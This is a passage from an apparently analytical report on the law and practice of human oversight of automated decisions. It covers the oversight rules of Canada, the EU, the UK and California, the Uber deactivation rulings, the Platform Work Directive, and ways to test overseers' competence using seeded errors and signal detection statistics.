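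The peer reviewer's role is closer to that of a bank's validator than to the caseworker's. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at levels 2 to 4 must undergo peer review. The reviewer can come from another public body, a university, a relevant non-governmental organisation or a specialist company. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production, so outsiders can examine it before the first claimant receives a decision. But the department chooses the reviewer, and the requirement that the reviewer be "qualified" is another open standard.

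The levels are only as reliable as the score. If a department reports enough measures to reduce risk, its raw score is cut by 15%. The disability system's 58% would become 0.85 × 58, or about 49%, which would return the system to level 2. The department would then no longer need a human decision-maker or a training course under Appendix C. (Measures taken later because Appendix C requires them don't lower the level.) The 2024 version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also told departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they could not answer. A department that could not answer questions about harm could therefore end up with weaker requirements.

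The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for compliance. If a department doesn't comply, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate that the Financial Administration Act allows, but there is no fixed penalty for deploying untrained staff. The secretariat planned to publish amendments in late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so a department should check the current appendix before relying on the 2024 requirements.

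### Model clauses in the EU and guidance in the UK

European public buyers can choose to add the EU model contractual clauses for AI to their contracts, and can adapt them. A community of public procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current clauses in March 2025, in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses build on standard terms that the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018.

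In the high-risk version, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and must put oversight measures in place before delivery. Those measures, which can include training the buyer's staff, must enable overseers to do what Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists.

The clauses turn the provider's public-law duty under the Act into a contractual promise that the buyer can enforce. They take effect when the parties sign, so a city that buys benefits software today can demand oversight functions and training well before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The clauses also let the buyer audit the supplier's compliance.

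However, the clauses require little of the buyer. They don't specify how many caseworkers the city must train, how competent they must become or what happens if the city sends nobody to the course. They also leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract. That contract needs to include an acceptance test and a right to withhold payment in case the promised override button is missing at delivery. Otherwise the city must rely on general contract law, which is a slow remedy while claimants are waiting.

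The UK has relied mainly on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, has ten principles for public bodies. One calls for "meaningful human control" at the right stages, and another for the skills and expertise to implement and use AI. A third advises teams to involve their commercial colleagues from the start, which makes it easier to include training in the specification while suppliers are still competing for the work. Where nobody can check each output in real time, as with a chatbot, the playbook calls for human control at other stages, such as testing before launch.

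PPN 017, a procurement policy note from the same month, contains questions buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI in writing tenders and delivering services. A department may learn from the answers that its new payroll service includes AI, but it will learn little about whether its staff can oversee the system.

A British department has principles about its own staff, which the EU clauses mostly lack, but it must write the supplier's obligations itself. No outside body checks before launch that its overseers are competent, and the playbook has no penalties. The Procurement Act 2023 offers a partial substitute. For most contracts above £5 million, the buyer must set at least three performance indicators, assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the result. One indicator could be the share of caseworkers who pass a test after the supplier's course. A supplier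 with a poor record may be excluded from later contracts, so it would have some reason to make its course work.

### Clinical safety officers in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England goes further than the other buyers in this section by naming a role and the kind of person who can fill it. Two mandatory information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 apply to health software, whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital. Each standard requires the organisation it covers to appoint a *clinical safety officer*.

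This officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician with current registration with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council for doctors. The officer must also understand risk management and how to apply it in clinical work, and be suitably trained in it. An inspector can check the registration in a public register. The other requirements are harder to verify, because "suitably qualified and experienced" leaves the organisation to judge how much a nurse or doctor needs to know about the particular software.

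For example, a product might listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. The manufacturer's clinical safety officer might identify the hazard that a draft omits a penicillin allergy. The manufacturer records this in a *hazard log*, estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, and lists the controls, such as a screen that highlights medicines and allergies for the doctor to confirm. It then explains in a *clinical safety case report* why the remaining risk is acceptable. The officer must approve this report.

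The hospital has to do its own assessment, because the manufacturer doesn't know its wards. The hospital's officer might find that the emergency department is too noisy for reliable transcription, or that temporary doctors start work without having seen the product. The hospital could keep the product out of that department or train those doctors. The officer approves the hospital's own safety case before the product goes live, and the hospital reviews the case when the software or its use changes.

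The officer examines the system and the conditions of its use, while the doctor checks each note. DCB0160 does not require every doctor who uses the product to have the officer's knowledge of risk. In the safety case, the doctor's competence counts as a risk control. If the hospital argues that doctors will notice omitted allergies, a careful officer would ask for evidence that they do, such as results from a test with deliberately inserted errors, though the standard does not prescribe one.

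The standards affect purchasing through the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a questionnaire that NHS buyers use to assess products. Buyers use it to ask suppliers for evidence that they comply with DCB0129, including their safety officer, safety case and hazard log. A buyer can reject a product if these are missing, and a hospital needs the same documents for its own work under DCB0160. The supplier's files therefore reach the person who has to prepare the hospital's staff. Purchasing rules in the other countries leave this largely to negotiation.

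No outside body has to certify either safety case. The manufacturer's officer checks the manufacturer's case before release, and the hospital's officer checks the hospital's before use. Each usually works for the organisation whose product or project they assess. Neither standard requires the independence that US bank supervisors expect of people who challenge a model, but an officer who approves a plainly unsafe product could have to answer to a professional regulator. The standards set no fine for deploying a product without a safety case. A hospital that does so takes on the legal risk if a patient is harmed, and NHS England can intervene, as it did in June 2025 when it warned NHS organisations about AI note-taking products that did not meet its requirements.

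## Authority: the power to override and protection for using it

In the English health service, a clinical safety officer who considers a product unsafe can refuse to approve the hospital's safety case. Many overseers have much less power. Suppose a food delivery platform's software flags a courier for claiming payment for deliveries that were never made, but a reviewer in the fraud team sees from the map that the courier's phone lost its signal in a tunnel. If the reviewer can only add a comment to the file, the courier still loses the account, even though the reviewer found the error.

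### Formal and practical authority

*Formal authority*, the right to override, is usually set out in a procedure or job description. *Practical authority* is the ability to use that right in daily work. It depends on enough time, information besides the software's output, workload targets that leave room for disagreement, and no penalty for disagreeing.

Targets alone can remove much of a reviewer's authority to override. Suppose the platform lets the reviewer reinstate couriers but expects 60 decisions in an eight-hour day. Confirming a flag takes 6 minutes, but overriding one takes 25 because the reviewer must write a justification and get a colleague's signature. The reviewer can override at most six flags a day and still meet the target, since 54 × 6 + 6 × 25 = 474 of the 480 minutes. If the software wrongly flags ten of the 60 couriers, the reviewer must either miss the target or let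 at least four of them lose their accounts.

Fear of blame can also lead a cautious reviewer to confirm doubtful flags, even when there is plenty of time. If the reviewer reinstates a courier who then steals €2,000, a manager can trace the loss to that decision, but if the reviewer confirms a wrong flag, the courier loses work and the platform may never find out about the mistake.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires "authority" without explaining it, and US bank guidance calls for standing in the organisation. The test in data protection law is instead whether a person had enough influence on a decision for it to count as a human decision.

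### When the law treats a decision as human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines, last revised in 2018, that require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the person must also be authorised and competent to change the decision. According to *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018), someone who "routinely" applies the model's output does not meet this requirement.

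The reviewer needs authority over the individual decision. A fraud reviewer who can reinstate a courier has this authority, even if they can't switch off the software. The guidelines also call for the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which takes time, but they set no limit on caseloads.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* says it is almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human actually made a decision. It also argues that a company can comply with the AI Act's rules on overseers and still take an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The argument relies on the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that the agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In that case, even a competent loan officer at the bank would become involved only after the decision had been made.

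Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify. In its 2020 guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office had already advised that it is not enough for reviewers to simply approve a system's recommendation. It expected them to weigh the recommendation against other factors and to have the authority and competence to go against it. Nothing in the Act's wording contradicts that advice.

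The vagueness matters most for processes that mix human and automated decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines designs in which a person decides the cases where the software is uncertain, without its help, but may approve its confident predictions with little or no review. If only 15% of applicants get a careful human decision, the company can still truthfully say that its process involves people. An applicant in the other 85% has a good argument that the decision about them was automated, because the Act refers to the taking of "the decision", but the courts have not settled the point.

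California's rules are the most specific. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions cover matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, and businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations exempt technology if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. To qualify, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

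An investigator could check each part of the Californian test by asking the reviewer to explain a score, reading the company's procedures to see who can change a decision, and examining the records of past reviews. If a reviewer had approved 90 results in 15 minutes, or one every ten seconds, it would be hard to argue that any analysis took place. But the test does not require the reviewer to know how the software tends to fail, and it does not protect anyone who disagrees with the software.

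Under all three tests, a company avoids some duties by involving a qualified person. In the EU, it avoids the restriction in Article 22. In the UK, it avoids the safeguards for automated decisions, such as the rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention. In California, it doesn't have to give notices or offer opt-outs. Companies therefore have as good a reason to exaggerate the strength of weak reviews as to give reviewers real authority.

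### The Uber ruling of 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal assessed such a description in a case brought by four Uber drivers. Uber had permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions.

*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's account of its process. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, then two members of Uber's operational risk team took the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information to confirm or rule out fraud. The law firm De Clercq adds that the two employees had to agree. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

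On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions or what qualifications and level of knowledge they had, so there was "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention", according to the judgment as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

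The employees worked in Kraków, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to another summary, WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, so the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

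As Uber described it, the procedure was quite demanding, since two people had to agree and either could apparently prevent a deactivation. The court found that Uber had not proved what these reviewers did, but it did not find that they lacked competence or authority. A company relying on human review therefore needs evidence of the reviewers' work as well as a description of their role.

The ruling is less helpful on competence, because the court did not specify which qualifications would have been enough. The interview decided the fourth driver's case, but an interview mainly shows that a person took part. An interviewer who does not understand the fraud software could listen to the driver and then follow the software's recommendation.

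Figures on how often reviewers disagreed with the software would have been useful evidence. If 5% of the software's flags are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that reviewers could confirm 200 flags in a row without confirming a wrong one is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 25,000. A company whose reviewers never disagree with its software would need to show that the software is extremely accurate.

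Uber maintained that its decisions had involved meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### Penalties and later cases against Uber

The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, including the factors it took into account and their general weight. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers. Uber had supplied only more information about the human review, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the union that supported the drivers. The €584,000 penalty was to grow by €4,000 for each further day Uber failed to comply.

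A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

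Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine was the second-largest under the GDPR at the time. Uber called it disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. Because the regulator found the decisions to be fully automated, the case does not settle how much competence or power a reviewer needs. The regulator's draft guidance of March 2025 is more useful on that question. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the regulator expects assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted.

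WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the claimant foundation's summary of a collective action brought in the Netherlands in 2026, alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. Even a very able reviewer could not consider each ride before a driver receives the offer. If the claim succeeds, adding an approval button would not fix the problem, and people would have to examine the pricing and allocation rules themselves.

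### Protection from dismissal in the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps. Article 10(2) requires platforms to ensure "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions.

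The last two elements of the table below concern practical authority, and only the directive expressly covers them.

| Rule | Knowledge | Power | Time or staff | Protection for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change the decision | Not specified | None |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified ("meaningful" involvement) | Not specified | None |
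| California's regulations | Ability to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Not specified | None |
| Platform Work Directive | Necessary competence and training | Authority to override automated decisions | Sufficient human resources | Against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |

The protection should cover more than dismissal. A platform that cut a reviewer's bonus for reinstating too many couriers would probably be imposing adverse treatment, but the reviewer might find this difficult to prove. When couriers allege that a platform dismissed them for exercising their rights, Article 23 can require the platform to prove another reason, but this rule does not extend to overseers.

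Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent such decisions in future, which may include changing or abandoning the system. Under Article 10(5), only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. That paragraph does not require the person to be competent, so a platform could argue that Article 10(2) covers its oversight team but not the employee who signs a deactivation, though this would defeat much of the article's purpose.

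Data protection authorities enforce these provisions where they concern data protection, with fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Whether punishing an overseer is a data protection matter is debatable. If it is not, national law will determine the penalty for doing so.

Most of this takes effect only once countries pass the directive into national law, and few had done so by the deadline of 2 December 2026. By 1 December, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws, and about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) puts the final number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok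 és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

In the remaining 23 countries, an overseer dismissed by a private platform generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against the employer. National courts must interpret existing employment law in line with the directive where they can, but this gives the overseer much less certain protection than an express rule would.

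### Whether protected overseers will override too often

An employer might object that such protection makes bad overseers harder to correct. A reviewer who doesn't have to fear discipline could reinstate couriers too readily, or give the benefit of the doubt mainly to couriers who share the reviewer's background.

Some evidence for this worry comes from US judges, who can depart from a risk score without any manager disciplining them. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk tool scored as low or moderate risk. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm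 when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, with the same formal authority. Removing everyone's authority would also have prevented those judges' good corrections, so the results support selecting and checking overseers more than weakening their authority.

One way to check overseers is to log their decisions and have someone review the log. *Unequal Uncertainty* proposes recording how uncertain the model was, whether the software intervened, such as by showing a warning, and whether and why the overseer agreed. Overseers should give reasons when they agree as well, because having to write a paragraph for every override and nothing for an approval adds to the pressure to approve.

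Logs can reveal bias, given enough cases. Suppose a reviewer reinstates 20% of 200 flagged couriers from one group and 10% of 200 from another. The standard error of that ten-point gap is about 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 couriers in each group it would be about 7 points, and the gap would prove little. The platform should also assign cases at random and compare the reviewer with colleagues, because the software may simply make more mistakes about one group. (To establish that a particular override was unnecessary, it would need a case with a known correct answer, as in a seeded-error test.)

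The same log could undermine the protection if managers used it to rank reviewers by how often they disagreed with the software, which Article 10(2) does not address. Because the article also requires overseers to be competent, a platform can presumably retrain or replace someone whose decisions show repeated errors or discrimination. The platform would have a weaker case if it relied only on the number of overrides, because the software may have been wrong that often.

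A platform could sensibly have someone outside the reviewer's line of management examine the reasons, and let a second reviewer reverse a mistaken override without any disciplinary action. Couriers can also check decisions, because Article 11 lets them request a review and receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. They will use this right against wrongful deactivations, but no courier will complain about being wrongly reinstated, so the platform has to look for those errors itself.

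## How an overseer's competence can be tested

A tester needs cases with known answers to measure whether an overseer can recognise a wrong output. Such cases are easy to prepare for a test but rare in daily work, so it is tempting to check only that the overseer attended a course.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the possible tests on a continuum from simple checklists to experiments. The paper is mainly about Article 14 of the AI Act, but a deployer testing its own overseers' competence faces the same choice.

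An auditor can use a checklist of statements drawn from the law and confirm each one, for example that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, that the overseer has received adequate training on the system's capacities and limitations, and that there is a stop button. For a recruiter, an auditor could confirm all of this in under an hour from a signed form, a course record and a look at the screen. The recruiter might still accept the system's output for every CV it misreads. The auditor would also have to decide how much training is "adequate".

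A longer list of requirements would help a little. It could include specific skills, or a limit on how long someone may oversee an AI without a break. But Langer and colleagues point out that such a list could go on indefinitely, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the assessment.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers observe whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions accurately. Researchers can also compare arrangements, for example by showing half of the recruiters an explanation of each score and the other half only the score. Unlike a checklist, an experiment provides evidence of whether the oversight works.

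Experiments are expensive, though, because they need people with a background in a field such as psychology or human-computer interaction, and reliable conclusions often take several studies. The results also may not apply to other settings. Recruiters who spot errors in engineers' CVs might do worse with nurses' CVs, and a tester could infer little from either result about an operator who has to stay alert at a control desk for hours.

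Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, since a recruiter who accepts everything the software recommends can also have a signed form and a course record. It would be safer to run experiments where a missed error could do serious harm, or where there are warning signs, such as a reviewer who has never overruled the software.

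They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best possible. Meanwhile, small businesses without a compliance department may hesitate to use AI at all.

### The Spanish agency's forced error mode

In its guide to human oversight, revised on 10 December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a "forced error" mode, a seeded-error test built into the AI system (AESIA, 2025). This test requires fewer resources than a full experiment but still measures what people do.

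The provider builds a mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer switches it on in a test environment. The system's future overseers respond to these outputs, and the deployer analyses their responses to judge how well they can monitor the system. AESIA advises deployers to do this before the system goes live and as a training exercise. Because the test environment uses data and cases like those of the live system, a deployer could repeat the exercise at any time.

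In one of AESIA's examples, a smart insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, software proposes an amount of financial aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and an official must notice and correct it. A deployer should record detection and correction separately, because a doctor who notices a wrong dose but replaces it with another wrong one has not protected the patient. It should probably also record the time taken, because an official who needs 40 minutes to find an error will not find it in a working day with 60 cases.

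AESIA keeps the mode out of live use because a planted error could lead to a real mistake. If a tired doctor approved the planted dose, the patient might inject it. The danger is smaller when the whole case can be fictitious. For example, an employer could add an invented applicant to a real list, although even this might push a real applicant off the shortlist. The drawback of keeping the mode out of live use is that overseers will probably look harder in a test than they do at work, as in the validation of medical devices.

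It makes sense for the provider to build the mode, since the provider should know how the system fails. But it can plant only the kinds of error it knows about, and it has a commercial interest in planting errors that overseers catch easily, because good results make the product look safe. A deployer can reduce both problems by adding wrong outputs it has come across itself. The results might also go unrecorded, because AESIA's list of documents that can help to show compliance includes the provider's manuals for this mode but not the deployer's results.

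In the guide, AESIA also recommends training everyone who interacts with a high-risk system and evaluating whether they have absorbed the material, which is more demanding than recording attendance. For the insulin pump, it suggests continuous evaluation, with special attention when a new version arrives.

None of this guidance is legally binding, and AESIA writes only that a system "may" include the forced error mode. It does not specify a number of errors or a passing score. A Spanish employer would not breach the AI Act merely by ignoring the advice, but it might have to explain how else it knows that its overseers are competent.

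### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

AESIA mentions only analysing how overseers respond to deliberate errors. A deployer should also score how they respond to correct outputs in the same test, so that nobody can pass by objecting to everything.

*Signal detection theory*, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two results. Langer and Baum applied it to human oversight in a 2024 paper with Nadine Schlicker. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer objects to, and the *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer objects to.

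In the standard model, each output gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. If the impressions follow two normal curves with the same spread, the distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.10) = −1.28. The distance d′ is the overseer's *sensitivity*. It is 0 for someone who objects equally often to right and wrong outputs, and it grows as the overseer gets better at telling them apart.

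The table shows three recruiters who each review 1,000 applications, 20 of which the software has scored wrongly.

| Recruiter | H | F | d′ | Errors caught (of 20) | Wrong objections (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 18 | 98 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 18 | 490 |
| Trusting | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 14 | 20 |

The balanced and the suspicious recruiter catch the same number of errors, but the suspicious one also objects to half of the sound scores, so the employer gets little benefit from the software. Even for the balanced recruiter, only 18 of 116 objections (16%) concern real errors. This share is low mainly because errors are rare, but a manager who saw it alone might conclude that the recruiter overrules the software too readily.

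The trusting recruiter is about as sensitive as the balanced one but needs more evidence before objecting, and therefore misses six errors instead of two. Because d′ hides this difference, a test report should give H and F as well. (For an overseer who catches every error, d′ has no finite value, because z(1) is infinite. Testers usually adjust perfect scores slightly before they calculate it.)

A low hit rate can mean that the recruiter can't read CVs well or that the recruiter trusts the software too much. To find out which, an employer could have the recruiter judge 40 CVs without the software and 40 comparable ones with misleading scores. If the recruiter gets 36 right alone and 28 right with the scores, the software's influence is the likely cause. If the recruiter gets 28 right both times, the cause is more likely a lack of skill, and a warning about automation bias won't help much.

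Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias, but a recruiter can be fully aware of it, pass a quiz on it and still follow the software too often.

### How many planted errors a test needs

A recruiter who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 90%. With only 20 errors, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the recruiter may miss almost one error in three or hardly any.

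To show with 95% confidence that a recruiter catches at least 90% of an AI's errors, an employer must test the recruiter on at least 29 errors, and the recruiter must catch them all. Someone whose true rate was exactly 90% would have a 4.7% chance (0.90²⁹) of doing so, just under the 5% risk of a wrong pass that 95% confidence allows. If the employer accepts one miss, the test must include at least 46 errors.

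Such a test would fail many good overseers. A recruiter who catches 95% of errors in the long run would catch 29 in a row, and so pass, only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). A longer test that allowed some misses would be fairer but would take more working time.

How long the test takes depends on how rare the planted errors are. If 2% of applications contain an error, as in the table above, a test with 29 errors needs 1,450 applications, or about 72 hours at three minutes each. If half contain an error, 58 applications are enough and the test takes about three hours. But the recruiter will soon notice that about half the scores are wrong, and may object more readily than on an ordinary day, when most objections would be mistaken. The short test could then overstate how many errors the recruiter catches at work. Spreading fewer errors over several months is a compromise, but the result arrives late.

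An employer can measure a group's average hit rate more precisely than one person's. If ten recruiters together catch 180 of 200 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their average hit rate is about 85% to 94%. But one of the ten might have caught only 11 of 20. Group results in human factors validation of medical devices can also hide one person's poor performance.

These calculations suit overseers who approve outputs one by one. For someone who monitors a running system, a tester could simulate a fault late in a shift and measure how long the person takes to stop the system. For someone who examines the system itself, such as a bank's validator, a tester could hand over a model with a known flaw, perhaps one whose training data left out part-time workers, and see whether the validator finds it. An exercise like that could take days, and few organisations would repeat it 29 times,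 so the result would be much less certain.

### The draft European standard

A technical standard could settle at least some of these choices. The European standards bodies have been working on a multi-part framework for trustworthy AI, and human oversight is now in Part 3, the draft of which is prEN 18229-3:2026. VDE expected Part 1 to cover human oversight, including the competence of the people a deployer designates, and AESIA also refers readers to Part 1. Both references are out of date, because Part 1 now covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

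The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the draft, includes a clause on testing for automation bias and another on training material for "designated persons", presumably the overseers. It also includes clauses on overload, reviewing oversight assignments, and functions that let people disregard, override or reverse an output. The only clause listed on the competency of reviewers is under remote biometric identification, along with one on their independence.

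No heading refers to the competence of people who oversee other systems, such as recruitment software. Competence requirements could still appear in a broader clause, such as the one on instructions for use, where VDE expected them.

The contents list does not show who would take the test for automation bias, or how. The next clause starts on the same page, so the clause on this test has little room for sample sizes and scoring. BSI, the British standards body, states in the scope of its *AI trustworthiness framework* that the document is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider would most naturally test its design with a sample of users rather than the particular recruiter whom an employer assigns under Article 26(2).

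DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. The standards bodies do not appear to have published the result of the enquiry by early December. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If the measure covers Part 3 and the enquiry is positive, anyone who asked in September for a general clause on competence may have to wait for the second edition.

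The only precedent, CEN and CENELEC's quality management standard, suggests that Part 3 could arrive just in time. In October 2025 the two bodies expected to open the enquiry on that standard within weeks. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the European Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, about a year later. At the same pace, the Commission would cite Part 3 around August 2027, about four months before Article 26 applies to recruitment software.

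Outsiders can't easily follow the discussion. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 27 November 2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in this work. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had told a complainant that participants in the standards committee share its minutes and list of members among themselves, but that data protection and copyright prevent wider release of the minutes. A recruiters' association or a patients' group therefore has no simple way to learn who argued for or against a clause on overseers' competence.

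ISO/IEC 42105, an international document, also appears to be unfinished. It guides organisations of every type on the human control and monitoring of AI systems, according to *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The draft dates from November 2025, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German enquiry. Because the document is guidance, it probably won't set a binding score either.

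The European bodies have meanwhile drafted a whole standard on a different occupation, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025).

### Pass marks, disputed answers and expiry

Neither the AI Act nor the device rules set a minimum hit rate for an overseer. A single figure for all systems would make little sense, because the right balance between missed errors and wrong objections depends on how much harm each does. If a missed error does 50 times as much harm as a wrong objection, the balanced recruiter in the earlier table causes 2 × 50 + 98 = 198 units of harm, and the trusting one causes 6 × 50 + 20 = 320. If a missed error does only 10 times as much harm, the totals are 118 and 80, and the trusting recruiter is the better overseer.

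Regulators could set separate pass marks for people who oversee AI that recommends insulin doses and people who oversee AI that scores CVs, but they would first have to quantify the harm that overseers' mistakes could cause, and people will disagree about the figures. If every deployer sets its own pass mark, some will choose one that their current staff can meet. Publishing the mark and the reasons for it would at least let others object.

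Some cases have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues use fairness as their example, because its definitions cannot all be met at once. If one group of 100 applicants includes 50 qualified people and another group of 100 includes 20, software that shortlists exactly the qualified people selects 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. To shortlist 35% of each group, it would have to leave out at least 15 qualified people from the first and include at least 15 unqualified people from the second. Somebody who defines fairness as equal selection rates would treat the first shortlist as an error that the recruiter should catch, while somebody who defines it as equal treatment of equally qualified people would object to the second.

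A tester can avoid the dispute over what counts as fair by planting only undisputed errors, such as a degree that the software failed to read. However, this tests only part of the job, and the recruiter could pass without ever having noticed an unfair pattern. Alternatively, the employer could choose a definition of fairness in advance and test whether overseers apply it. This is a reasonable test of training, but it does not show that the employer chose the right definition.

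Test results can also become outdated when the AI system changes. When a provider retrains its ranking model, new misreadings may replace the old ones, so a recruiter who knew the previous version's weaknesses may look for the wrong thing. AESIA's advice to give special attention to new versions covers changes to the data as well as to the model. Langer and colleagues note that it is hard to decide how often to repeat the tests, for instance after each update or each change of staff. If a provider updates its software every quarter and an employer gives 12 recruiters a three-hour test each time, testing takes 144 working hours a year. The employer could save time with a short retest focused on what the provider changed, if the provider discloses the changes.

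An overseer's competence may change even if the software stays the same. The ability to oversee a system "decays precisely when the system is good", according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. The paper assumes this rather than measuring it, but it is plausible because overseers get little practice when errors are rare, as with mammograms. A good test result from last year is therefore weaker evidence of an overseer's current competence if the system is reliable than if it often fails.

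### How testable each requirement is

In the table below, a requirement is testable if two inspectors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. It is partly testable if they could check only part of it, or if they could check something relevant about the overseer but would have to choose the standard themselves. It is not testable if the rule gives them no usable measure of the overseer. The testable requirements mostly concern things that are easier to measure than oversight, such as how much someone has read or whether they finished a course.

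| Requirement | Rating | What an inspector could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2): necessary competence | Partly testable | The abilities listed in Article 14(4), for example with planted errors | The required score |
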